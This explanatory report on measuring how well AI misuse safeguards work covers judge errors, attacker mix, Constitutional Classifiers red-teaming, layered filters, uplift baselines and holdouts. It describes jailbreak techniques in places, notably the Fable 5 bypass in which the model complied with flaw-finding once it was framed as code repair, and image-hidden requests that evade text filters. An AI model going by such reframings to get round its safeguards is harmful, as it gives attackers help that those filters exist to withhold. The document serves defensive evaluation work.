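Even when two tests measure the same thing, errors by the judge can make equally safe systems look different. The formula for a classifier's flags also works for a judge, with α as the true probability of success, TPR as the judge's sensitivity and FPR as 1 minus its specificity:

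**Expected success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)**

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates still differ by 14 percentage points, because the judge makes different kinds of errors:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
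| Real successes recognized (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures counted as successes (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

When a safeguard is strong, false positives matter most because nearly all attacks fail. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed and the judge recognizes 90% of them. With no false positives, the measured rate is 0.9%. If a new judge recognizes the same share of successes but wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes, the measured rate becomes 3.9%, and the safeguard seems to let through about four times as many attacks as before. The Rogan–Gladen correction applies here too and is just as fragile.

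Commonly used judges apply very different standards. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) includes one that counts any response as a success unless it contains one of 37 refusal phrases, so even a useless answer can count. Another rates harm from 1 to 5 and counts a score of 3 or higher as a success. *GuidedBench*, a benchmark based on a review of 37 jailbreak studies, attributes misleading results to the lack of criteria specific to each question. Detailed guidelines for each case reduced the variance between judges by at least 76%. A developer can also check its judge against human ratings, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does, but Chouldechova and colleagues recommend doing this separately for each system and each kind of attack.

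#### Questions that are not harmful

A test may also include questions that the system is allowed to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as violating OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category and presented them as a weakness in the models.

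Some questions and attacks are also harder than others. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that a single success rate combines several causes of failure, and they introduce a statistical model to separate them. An evaluator with access to the old system can take a simpler approach and run the same attacks on the old and new versions, with the same number of tries and a judge whose errors are known for each version.

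### Weighting efficacy by attacker mix

A valid test still describes only the attackers who took part in it. To apply the result to real use, an evaluator can measure efficacy separately for each type of attacker and take an average weighted by how common each type is:

**Efficacy in use = w₁ × e₁ + w₂ × e₂ + …**

Here e₁ is the efficacy against the first type of attacker, and w₁ is that type's share of the attempts that would succeed with no safeguard.

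Suppose a filter stops 99% of such attempts by novices and 80% of those by experts. If experts make 5% of them, efficacy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 98%. If experts make 30%, it is 93%. In a month with 500 attempts that would otherwise succeed, the results are:

| | 5% experts | 30% experts |
|---|---|---|
| Novice attempts | 475 | 350 |
| Expert attempts | 25 | 150 |
| Incidents caused by novices | 4.75 | 3.5 |
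| Incidents caused by experts | 5 | 30 |
| Total incidents | 9.75 | 33.5 |
| Efficacy | 98.05% | 93.3% |

Incidents more than triple even though the filter and the number of attempts stay the same. The developer's 40 incidents could therefore come from a weaker filter, more attempts, or a change in the mix of attackers. The change in mix would account for all 40 if experts made 37% of the attempts.

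An evaluator who can tell which incidents experts caused can check whether the experts' share has changed. When experts make 5% of the attempts, they cause about half the incidents, and when they make 30%, they cause about 90%. If the filter had weakened equally against everyone, or if both groups had increased their attempts in the same proportion, experts would still cause about half. Repeating the original red-team tests on the current filter would then help show whether the filter itself has weakened. The experts' share is a less reliable sign if they are better at hiding their successes, because the known incidents will include too few of theirs.

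The weights should count only attempts that would succeed without the filter. Counting all attempts gives experts too little weight, because more of their attempts would succeed. Suppose experts make 50 of 1,000 attempts, and 90% of theirs would succeed without the filter, compared with 40% of the novices'. Experts then account for 45 of the 425 attempts that would succeed, or 11%, and the leak rate is 3.0% instead of the 1.95% in the first column.

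Testers are also likely to know a filter's efficacy against experts least well, because skilled attackers are scarce and expensive. If the filter stops 70% of expert attempts instead of the estimated 80%, the leak rate is 2.45% instead of 1.95% when experts make 5% of the attempts, but 9.7% instead of 6.7% when they make 30%. An error that hardly matters at launch can therefore become serious as experts make more of the attempts. Higher-risk accounts made up a growing share of those Anthropic banned, which suggests that the mix of attackers can change greatly within a year, though the risk ratings do not measure skill directly.

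A single efficacy figure hides all this. GovAI outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all of a deployment's protections to show whether they are adequate against different threat actors.

### Tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests of a misuse filter. Its Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that check users' requests and the main model's replies, and block dangerous material. Anthropic trains them on examples that another model writes from a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

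#### The 2025 results

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested the original system on synthetic attacks, which software had assembled, that sought information about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%, or 4.4% according to Anthropic's announcement. In a separate test, the researchers replayed a sample of prompts that human red-teamers had written:

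| Attacks | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Implied efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 86% | 4.4% | 95% |
| Written by red-teamers | about 14% | 0.5% | 96% |

The efficacies are close, although the tests used different versions of the classifiers and covered different subjects. The success rates without classifiers differ sixfold because of how the researchers chose the attacks. They discarded synthetic attacks that failed against a model with no safety training, so 86% is the success rate for attacks already known to work on such a model. In the other test, red-teamers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filter, and even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only about 16% of the time. Neither 86% nor 14% measures how often real attackers would succeed without the classifiers, even with the model's own refusals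 included.

The fall to 4.4% is good evidence that the classifiers could recognize unfamiliar attacks, because the test used methods absent from part of their training data. But a fixed set of attacks can't show what happens when a person sees a refusal, revises the request and tries again.

Anthropic offered human red-teamers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by the company's estimate. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions in at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. The easiest question had over 30 successful reports and the hardest had four, so a different list of questions could have produced a very different success rate.

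The classifiers in that contest were a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. The improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the red-teamers had not targeted it. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming and the 0.38-point increase therefore describe different systems.

Sharma and colleagues also found errors that could have made the classifiers look worse than they were. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the judge, for example by earning points for length. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a software fault that let text through after the classifier had flagged it. The classifier had worked, but users would still have received the text if the fault had reached a product.

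#### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report tests of four versions. They count "high-risk vulnerabilities", defined as attacks that get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Refusal rate on real traffic |
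|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Judges question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheaper first check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the production version, and none found a method that answered all eight questions at that level of detail. This is strong evidence that an attacker with similar skills, tools and time would struggle to find one. The evidence that the production version is safer than its predecessors is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

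The discovery rate also differs from a leak rate because it measures how much work it took to find a vulnerability. Once someone has found one, they can use it repeatedly or give it to others, so one discovery in 198,000 queries doesn't mean that only one in 198,000 real attempts would succeed.

Results for the version whose first check uses less compute depended on who the attackers were. Participants in the prize program found no jailbreak that got answers to all the questions, but experts working outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An evaluator who saw only the program's results would have overestimated how well the filter worked against experts.

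A count of successful attacks may also overstate the harm they do. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion methods to a set of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Attackers who use such methods may get past the filter but receive worse answers, which would lower h, the harm per success. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting the severity of each jailbreak by the likelihood that someone could carry out the threat after receiving the response. A success rate that counts every harmful answer equally leaves out both the quality of the answer and the likelihood that someone could act on it.

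Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the production version in shadow mode on real traffic for a month. The rate mainly measures the burden on legitimate users. In 10 million queries, the filter would flag 5,000. If 1 query in 10,000 were misuse, 1,000 would be misuse in total, so at least 4,000 of the flags would be false. The filter could have caught all 1,000 or none of them and still flagged 0.05%, so the rate is weak evidence of how well it catches misuse. The rate does show that this version, unlike the 2025 prototype, did not achieve its red-team results by refusing a large share of ordinary requests.

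### Whether better scores mean a safer system

Later independent tests found large differences between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro took less than $300.

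A price is easier than a percentage to relate to real attackers, because an evaluator can ask who would be willing to pay it. But these prices assume a low-effort attacker using one set of tools. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, and FAR.AI says its result for the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety".

Other scores are further removed from real use. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, including under common adversarial techniques. The index is meant to help people choose a model, and an evaluator can't use it to learn who is attacking a particular product or how often. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports that the safety benchmark developers who took part did not use such benchmarks to evaluate deployed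 systems and did not maintain them over time.

Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that better safeguard scores do not prove that a deployed system is safer. A score can improve while safety in use declines if experts make a smaller share of the attacks in the test than in use. Suppose a developer retrains the filter above so that it stops 99.9% of novices, up from 99%, but only 75% of experts, down from 80%. On a test in which experts make 5% of the attacks, its score improves from 98.05% to 98.66%. If experts make 30% of the real attempts, efficacy in use falls from 93.3% to 92.4%, and incidents would rise by 13%.

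*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* identifies a limit that better training cannot remove. Some information is useful to both legitimate professionals and attackers, and a filter may have to tell them apart using context that anyone can copy. If it answers 90% of legitimate requests of a certain kind, it will also answer 90% of the attackers' exact copies, because it has no basis for treating identical requests differently. It therefore blocks only 10% of those copies, even if it stops 99% of openly malicious requests in a red-team test. The paper proves that a system that gives useful answers based on copyable evidence must also give attackers some help. It proposes adding trusted credentials that are hard to copy and that predict how people will use the answers.

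## Comparing with no safeguard and with no AI system

A red team can measure how much protection a filter adds by repeating its attacks with the filter off. In that test, the baseline is the same AI system without the safeguard. To measure how much harm a breach adds, the evaluator needs a second baseline, the world without the AI system, because some attackers would have succeeded anyway. People who disagree about whether a safeguard failed may be using different baselines, as Anthropic and the US government seem to have done in June 2026.

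The developer's original forecast shows how far apart the answers can be. Of 1,000 attempts, 500 would succeed with an unfiltered AI system. Suppose that 200 of those 500 could also succeed with other tools, and that everyone the filter stops goes on to try those tools. (In practice, some would give up.) The filter stops 98% of each group:

| | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No AI system | 200 |
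| AI system without the filter | 500 |
| AI system with the filter | 206 |

The filter stops 490 attempts, but 196 of the people it stops succeed by other means, so it prevents only 294 of the attacks that would succeed with no safeguard. It lets through 10 attempts, 4 of them by people who had another way to succeed, so there are 6 more successful attacks than there would be with no AI system.

If efficacy fell to 92%, there would be 40 incidents, which would add 24 successful attacks. Suppose other tools then improve until 450 of the 500 attempts could succeed without the AI system. The 40 incidents would now add only 4 successful attacks, although the total would have risen from 224 to 454. A breach can therefore matter less because attackers have better tools elsewhere.

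### Which part of the system refused

Most AI products have at least two ways to stop a harmful request. A filter can block it, or the model can refuse because its developer trained it to. Test reports usually give only the combined result, but *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts the two separately. When a filter blocks a request, a fixed message replaces the model's reply, so no request can count as both a block and a model refusal. Testers can separate the two using responses they have already stored.

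The researchers placed one text filter in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful requests in each test:

| What the filter could read | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

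Attackers can bring about the first two situations. The third can't occur in real use, because if the filter received the plain request, there would be no disguise. It arises when test software gives the filter the original question from the dataset instead of the version the attacker would send. Zhang and colleagues traced the mistake to reference code with only one field for the request. They found that other test software could allow the same mistake, but they found no published figure that the mistake had inflated.

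The filter's share of refusals is not a measure of the harm it prevents. If the model would have refused all 98 blocked requests anyway, a filter with a 99% share prevents nothing. A filter with a 41% share could be stopping exactly the requests that the model would have answered. To find out, testers must send the same requests with the filter removed. Zhang and colleagues did this too, and their results imply the following efficacies when the filter reads what the attacker sent:

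| Model and disguise | Filter's share | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter | Implied efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, first disguise | 45% | 57% | 48% | 16% |
| InternVL3, second disguise | 41% | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| Pixtral, first disguise | 44% | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Pixtral, second disguise | 41% | 51% | 31% | 39% |

The share hardly changes from row to row, while the efficacy more than doubles. The row with the highest share has the lowest efficacy. In each test the filter blocked 28 to 30 requests, but the number of harmful answers fell by only 9 to 20, so many of the blocked requests would have failed anyway. These values are rough because each test used 100 requests, and one of the four reductions was not statistically significant.

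When the filter received the plain request, attack success fell to 1% in all four cases, which implies an efficacy of 97–98%. A developer who relied on that test would see 25 to 48 times as many successful attacks as predicted and might conclude that the threat had grown, although neither the attackers nor the filter had changed.

The model behind the filter also matters. When 100 requests were presented in images, a text-only filter blocked none of them, but InternVL3 refused 91. A filter that could read images blocked 99, and InternVL3 refused the other one. The totals stopped, 91 and 100, are similar because InternVL3 is cautious. Pixtral, which is less cautious, gave harmful answers 60% of the time with no filter, 59% and 61% with two text-only filters, and 2% with the filter that could read images. If a developer moved a text-only filter from a cautious model to a compliant one, incidents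 could jump because q in the formula had risen, even though the filter and the attackers had not changed. Evaluators therefore need a new run without the filter whenever the developer replaces the model.

Testers also need to send harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything has a perfect safety score. On Google's Gemini models, the setup with the best safety result in the study refused 74–100% of comparable harmless requests.

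### Overlap between layers of safeguards

Developers often combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 1%. If they tend to miss the same attacks, the rate is higher. With p₁ and p₂ as the two miss rates and ρ as the correlation between the misses:

**Share that both miss = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))**

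With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. If 500 attempts would otherwise succeed, a developer who assumed no correlation would expect 5 incidents, but 27 or 28 would occur. An evaluator could easily mistake the difference for a fivefold rise in attempts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Their attack software knew which safeguards it faced and adapted to them. One safeguard, a separate AI model that classifies requests and replies (a "guard model"), was far stronger than the rest:

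| Safeguards in place | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| Best of the other six, alone | 65% |
| The other six together, as predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| The other six together, as measured | 57% |
| All seven, as measured | 2% |

The prediction in the fourth row counts the harmful tasks on which all six safeguards had failed when tested one at a time. Attacks on the combined system succeeded more often than predicted. The researchers also tested four pairs of the weaker safeguards, and none let through fewer attacks than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

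These results show that a layer's contribution depends on which other layers are running. The six weaker layers cut attack success from 74% to 57% when they were the only protection, but made no detectable difference when the guard model was also running. An evaluator who removes one layer at a time might therefore conclude that none of the six matters and drop them all, which would let more attacks succeed if the guard model failed. Reports that use a "no safeguard" baseline should state exactly which layers were left running in it.

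A run without safeguards also helps explain why layered safeguards tend to miss the same tasks. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attack on the bare model, the results of pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.62. The misses of the six weaker safeguards had an average correlation of 0.585, and no pair of safeguards was distinguishable from the bare-model level, so the overlap doesn't by itself indicate a shared blind spot. The results were correlated mainly because some harmful tasks were easier than others. Accounting for difficulty removed 71% of the association between the weaker safeguards.

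In another test, neither of two filter layers blocked anything across 800 prompts, so both passed on the bare model's replies and the same attacks succeeded against both. Without a run on the bare model, an evaluator could have mistaken the two inactive filters for working filters with the same weakness.

Additional safeguards can increase the burden on legitimate users even when they add little protection. The model without safeguards refused 8% of a set of harmless requests. The combined system with all seven safeguards refused 83%, more than the 60% predicted from testing each safeguard separately.

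The exact percentages probably don't apply to commercial products, which use newer models and better-tuned filters. Even in the study, the guard model's result depended on the attack method. The first method succeeded against it 3% of the time, while a different one succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. The finding that separate tests underestimate how many attacks get through seems more general. On a second, more cautious model, the six weaker layers let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the 1.3% predicted from separate tests.

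### How much a breach adds

The second baseline requires evidence about people as well as filters. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing at least three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people using the AI system. They define uplift as a ratio:

**Uplift = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it**

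If 2% of novices complete a task using web search and 10% complete it with AI, the uplift, which is the ratio of the two rates, is 5. If no novices can complete it without AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the highest level of scrutiny. But the ratio doesn't show how many more people succeed. A rise from 20% to 60% is an uplift of only 3, but it adds 40 successes per 100 people, while the rise from 2% to 10% adds 8.

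Researchers running these experiments can't ask volunteers to carry out real attacks, so they use harmless substitute tasks, and the results apply to real attacks only to the extent that the tasks are alike. A small study that finds no significant uplift doesn't prove that there is none. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to show statistically that any effect lies below a limit set in advance. They also find that red-team reports rarely include a comparison with what people could do using conventional tools.

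In their design, the comparison group has no AI. Developers often instead compare their model with others that people can already use. If those models are just as capable, the first comparison could show an uplift of 5 and the second an uplift of 1, which means no advantage.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

The choice between these comparisons had large consequences in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic rated above every other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

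Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, an expert on the disclosure of software flaws, to review the report. As she explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems but complied when they presented the work as ordinary repair. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic says the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw in one case.

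*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening. The government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

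#### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. The company tested less capable models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, the filter failed by the first baseline because it let through something it normally blocked. The failure added little harm by the second baseline, because an attacker could have used another model.

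This is good evidence about the tasks in the report but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because the tasks were easy. Problems that every model can solve can't show which model is better. A more informative test would use the bypass while Fable 5 looks for flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 found them, the bypass would have exposed the abilities that the filters were meant to contain. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but the comparison it describes covers only the tasks in Amazon's report.

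Evidence about the filters' overall strength also favored the company. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the original and revised safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". In FAR.AI's later tests, nobody found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

#### The government's reasoning

Officials described the breach very differently, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the finding, and that the agency said it believed users could strip away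 Fable 5's guardrails. If the officials are right, a comparison on a few easy tasks would greatly understate the danger. Anthropic had repeatedly described the hacking skills of these models as too dangerous for public release, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its filters.

A narrow bypass could also be a sign that worse ones are possible. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the administration expected foreign adversaries to be able to do what American researchers had done. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the order cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Such users have more time and money than a corporate team in its first days with a new model. On this view, the bypass mattered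 because of what it revealed about the filters, even if the flaws in the report were trivial. The inference is reasonable, but a narrow bypass is only modest evidence that a universal one exists, since Anthropic expected to see many narrow ones.

The order also reflected concerns unrelated to the filters. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would be a failure of the access restrictions. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their talks about Fable 5. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, alleged that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused and that officials had given it no details in their first call. The order and the decision to lift it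 are therefore poor evidence of how well the filters worked.

#### Critics of the order

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models are "not uniquely good at these tasks" and that the order took the best tools away from defenders. Their experience is relevant to what other models can do, but their letter does not test the reported bypass because, according to Moussouris, the other signatories had not read Amazon's report. She considered the behavior defensive work rather than a bypass. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws.

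Others objected to the lack of public evidence. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on advanced models may sometimes be warranted, but that such decisions need a transparent, risk-based process. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* urged the Commerce Department to explain the threat publicly and say how likely other models were to have similar weaknesses. In a June 18 letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the department to set out its factual basis and technical evaluation. Outsiders can't weigh the NSA's conclusion against Anthropic's tests without knowing which tasks the agency considered and what it compared them with.

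#### The new filter and its cost

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure compares the filter with no safeguard and covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the filter works against attackers in general. Compared with no AI system, the improvement is probably small. If Anthropic is right that other models can do the same tasks, blocking them in Fable 5 prevents little harm. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. If the government was right that the technique exposed greater abilities, the new filter is much more valuable.

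Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter flags more harmless requests from legitimate users during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no figure.

The original filters deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and in its view the Amazon technique got only requests within this margin past the filters. The distinction is useful because a filter can miss a request it was set to block without exposing anything its developer considers dangerous. But outsiders can check such a claim only if the developer has said which requests belong in the margin. Anthropic published detailed lists after Fable 5 returned. A list published before the release would have been stronger evidence, because nobody could then suspect the company of defining the margin to fit the breach.

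Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defense. The block rate counts against the first prediction, and the extra false alarms support the second. In a later article, she criticized "trigger-happy guardrails" and argued that software flaws still exist when a model's guardrails make them harder to find.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

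Anthropic concluded from the dispute that companies and governments need a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic then published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other available tools can do the same |
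| Breadth | On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work? | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work to find, or the finder keeps it secret |

The sum of the scores determines one of five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor can raise the level if it seems to understate the risk, for example because no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

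In terms of the basic formula, capability gain concerns the harm a breach adds compared with the second baseline. Discoverability affects the number of attempts, A, because more people can try a technique that is easy to find. None of the axes measures the filter's efficacy. A very strong filter might miss only one jailbreak, which happens to be critical, while a weak filter might miss hundreds of low-severity ones.

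If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational, however broad, easy and well known the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had discovered the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high score for capability gain. If a jailbroken model did the same today, the gain would be zero, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

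Anthropic applies a similar rule to the filters themselves. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and treats flaws they can find as lower risk. As other models improve, more requests will move into the lower-risk group. An answer that counted as a serious failure in June could be acceptable a year later, so the number of serious failures could fall even if the filter had become no better at stopping them.

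### When every developer can point to the others

One objection to the scale is that developers would be grading breaches of their own products. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests and published the results. It also had a strong commercial interest in a low score, since a higher one could have kept its best model off the market. The rule against lowering a score only partly addresses this problem, because the assessor sets the initial score for capability gain, and a zero there determines the result.

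Other companies' involvement provides limited assurance because they could also benefit from lenient scoring. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Google sells competing models that the same scale would cover. But Amazon reported the bypass despite its investment, so a financial interest does not always keep a company quiet. Anyone with the tasks from the report could also easily check Anthropic's central claim by giving those tasks to the other models. A government laboratory or an independent tester could do this without publishing the technique, and could add harder tasks.

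Independent testing would not solve a deeper problem with the argument that a capability is available elsewhere. Suppose that 5% of attackers succeed with conventional tools and 40% succeed with any one of five equally capable AI models. Each developer can truthfully report that its own model adds nothing, since attackers could use one of the other four:

| Models available | Attackers who succeed |
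|---|---|
| All five | 40% |
| Any four | 40% |
| None | 5% |

Together the models add 35 percentage points, but their individual contributions sum to zero. The same can happen gradually. If each of seven models raises the success rate by 5 points over the one before, the rate climbs from 5% to 40%, but no developer reports a large gain.

This problem is hard to see in the Log4Shell example because the baseline rose for a mostly reassuring reason. Once the flaw was public, defenders could find and repair it as well as attackers could exploit it. If the baseline rises because several companies have released models that help attackers break into systems, capability gain still falls to zero even though the danger has grown. An assessor should therefore ask whether the other tools have made the target safer or only made attacks more common.

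Still, comparing a model with its rivals is right for some decisions. If attackers can do the same thing with eight other models, recalling one model will hardly reduce attacks and will inconvenience the defenders who use it. This was the strongest argument for restoring Fable 5, provided that the bypass exposed no more than Anthropic said. But it is the wrong comparison for deciding whether such capabilities should be widely available at all, or what rules should apply to all developers. Jassy's warning was partly about that broader question. According to Herrera and Nolan, he told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other companies.

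An assessor can inform both kinds of decision by reporting two scores for capability gain. One would compare the jailbroken model with everything now available, including other AI models. The other would compare it with a fixed list of conventional tools, as in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, so that this score would not fall when rivals released equally capable models. In the example of five models, the first score would be zero for each developer, and the second would show that attackers with any of the models succeed eight times as often as attackers without AI.

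## Holdouts and other randomized tests of safeguards

Red-team tests and uplift studies take place outside normal use, with attackers or volunteers whom the researchers have chosen. A company can make a similar comparison among its real users by running a holdout. It picks a small share of users at random, leaves the safeguard off for them, and counts the incidents in both groups. Since chance alone decides who is in which group, both contain on average the same proportion of attackers, with the same skills and aims. The number of attempts per user and their chance of success with no safeguard therefore cancel out:

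**Efficacy = 1 − (incident rate with the safeguard / incident rate without it)**

The rate in the held-out group also measures the threat, because it equals A × q per user. A holdout can't separate A from q, but the evaluator no longer needs q to find the safeguard's efficacy.

### Ten million users, with 1% held out

Suppose a company with 10 million users holds out 1% of them for a month:

| | Users | Incidents | Incidents per million users |
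|---|---|---|---|
| Held out | 100,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Guarded | 9,900,000 | 198 | 20 |

The incident rate with the safeguard is a tenth of the rate without it, so the estimated efficacy is 90%. If nobody had the safeguard, the company could expect about 2,000 incidents a month.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the small count in the held-out group. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of the two rates, 0.1, by exp(1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/198)) = 1.58 gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.063 to 0.158, which corresponds to an efficacy of about 84% to 94%. The size of the threat is less certain. A count of 20 is consistent with a true average of about 12 to 31, or 1,200 to 3,100 incidents across all users.

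Now suppose that incidents among guarded users later quadruple, to 792 a month. The count in the holdout indicates why:

| Incidents in the holdout | Unguarded rate per million | Guarded rate per million | Efficacy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 800 | 80 | 90% | The threat quadrupled |
| 40 | 400 | 80 | 80% | The threat and the leak rate both doubled |
| 20 | 200 | 80 | 60% | The leak rate quadrupled |

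The same test would help the developer who forecast 10 incidents and saw 40. A 1% holdout would have about 5 incidents if only the filter had weakened and about 20 if attempts had quadrupled. An evaluator who blamed a weaker filter for 10 or fewer incidents and a larger threat for 11 or more would be wrong about 1% of the time.

Holdouts don't work for very rare harms. If incidents were a thousand times rarer, we would expect 0.02 a month in the held-out group, and the company would have to wait about 80 years to see 20 incidents. A larger holdout wouldn't solve the problem, since there would be only 2 incidents a month even if the safeguard were removed for everyone. Evaluators of catastrophic misuse therefore have to rely on red teams.

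The estimate also depends on investigators looking equally hard in both groups. If they find half of all incidents in each, they count 10 among the held-out users and 99 among the others. The estimated efficacy is still 90%, but the threat seems half its true size. If they find all 20 incidents among the held-out users but only half of those among the others, efficacy appears to be 95%. The interval can also be too narrow, because it assumes that incidents are independent. If one user caused 12 of the 20, the true uncertainty is much larger. Counting the users who caused harm, instead of the incidents, reduces this problem.

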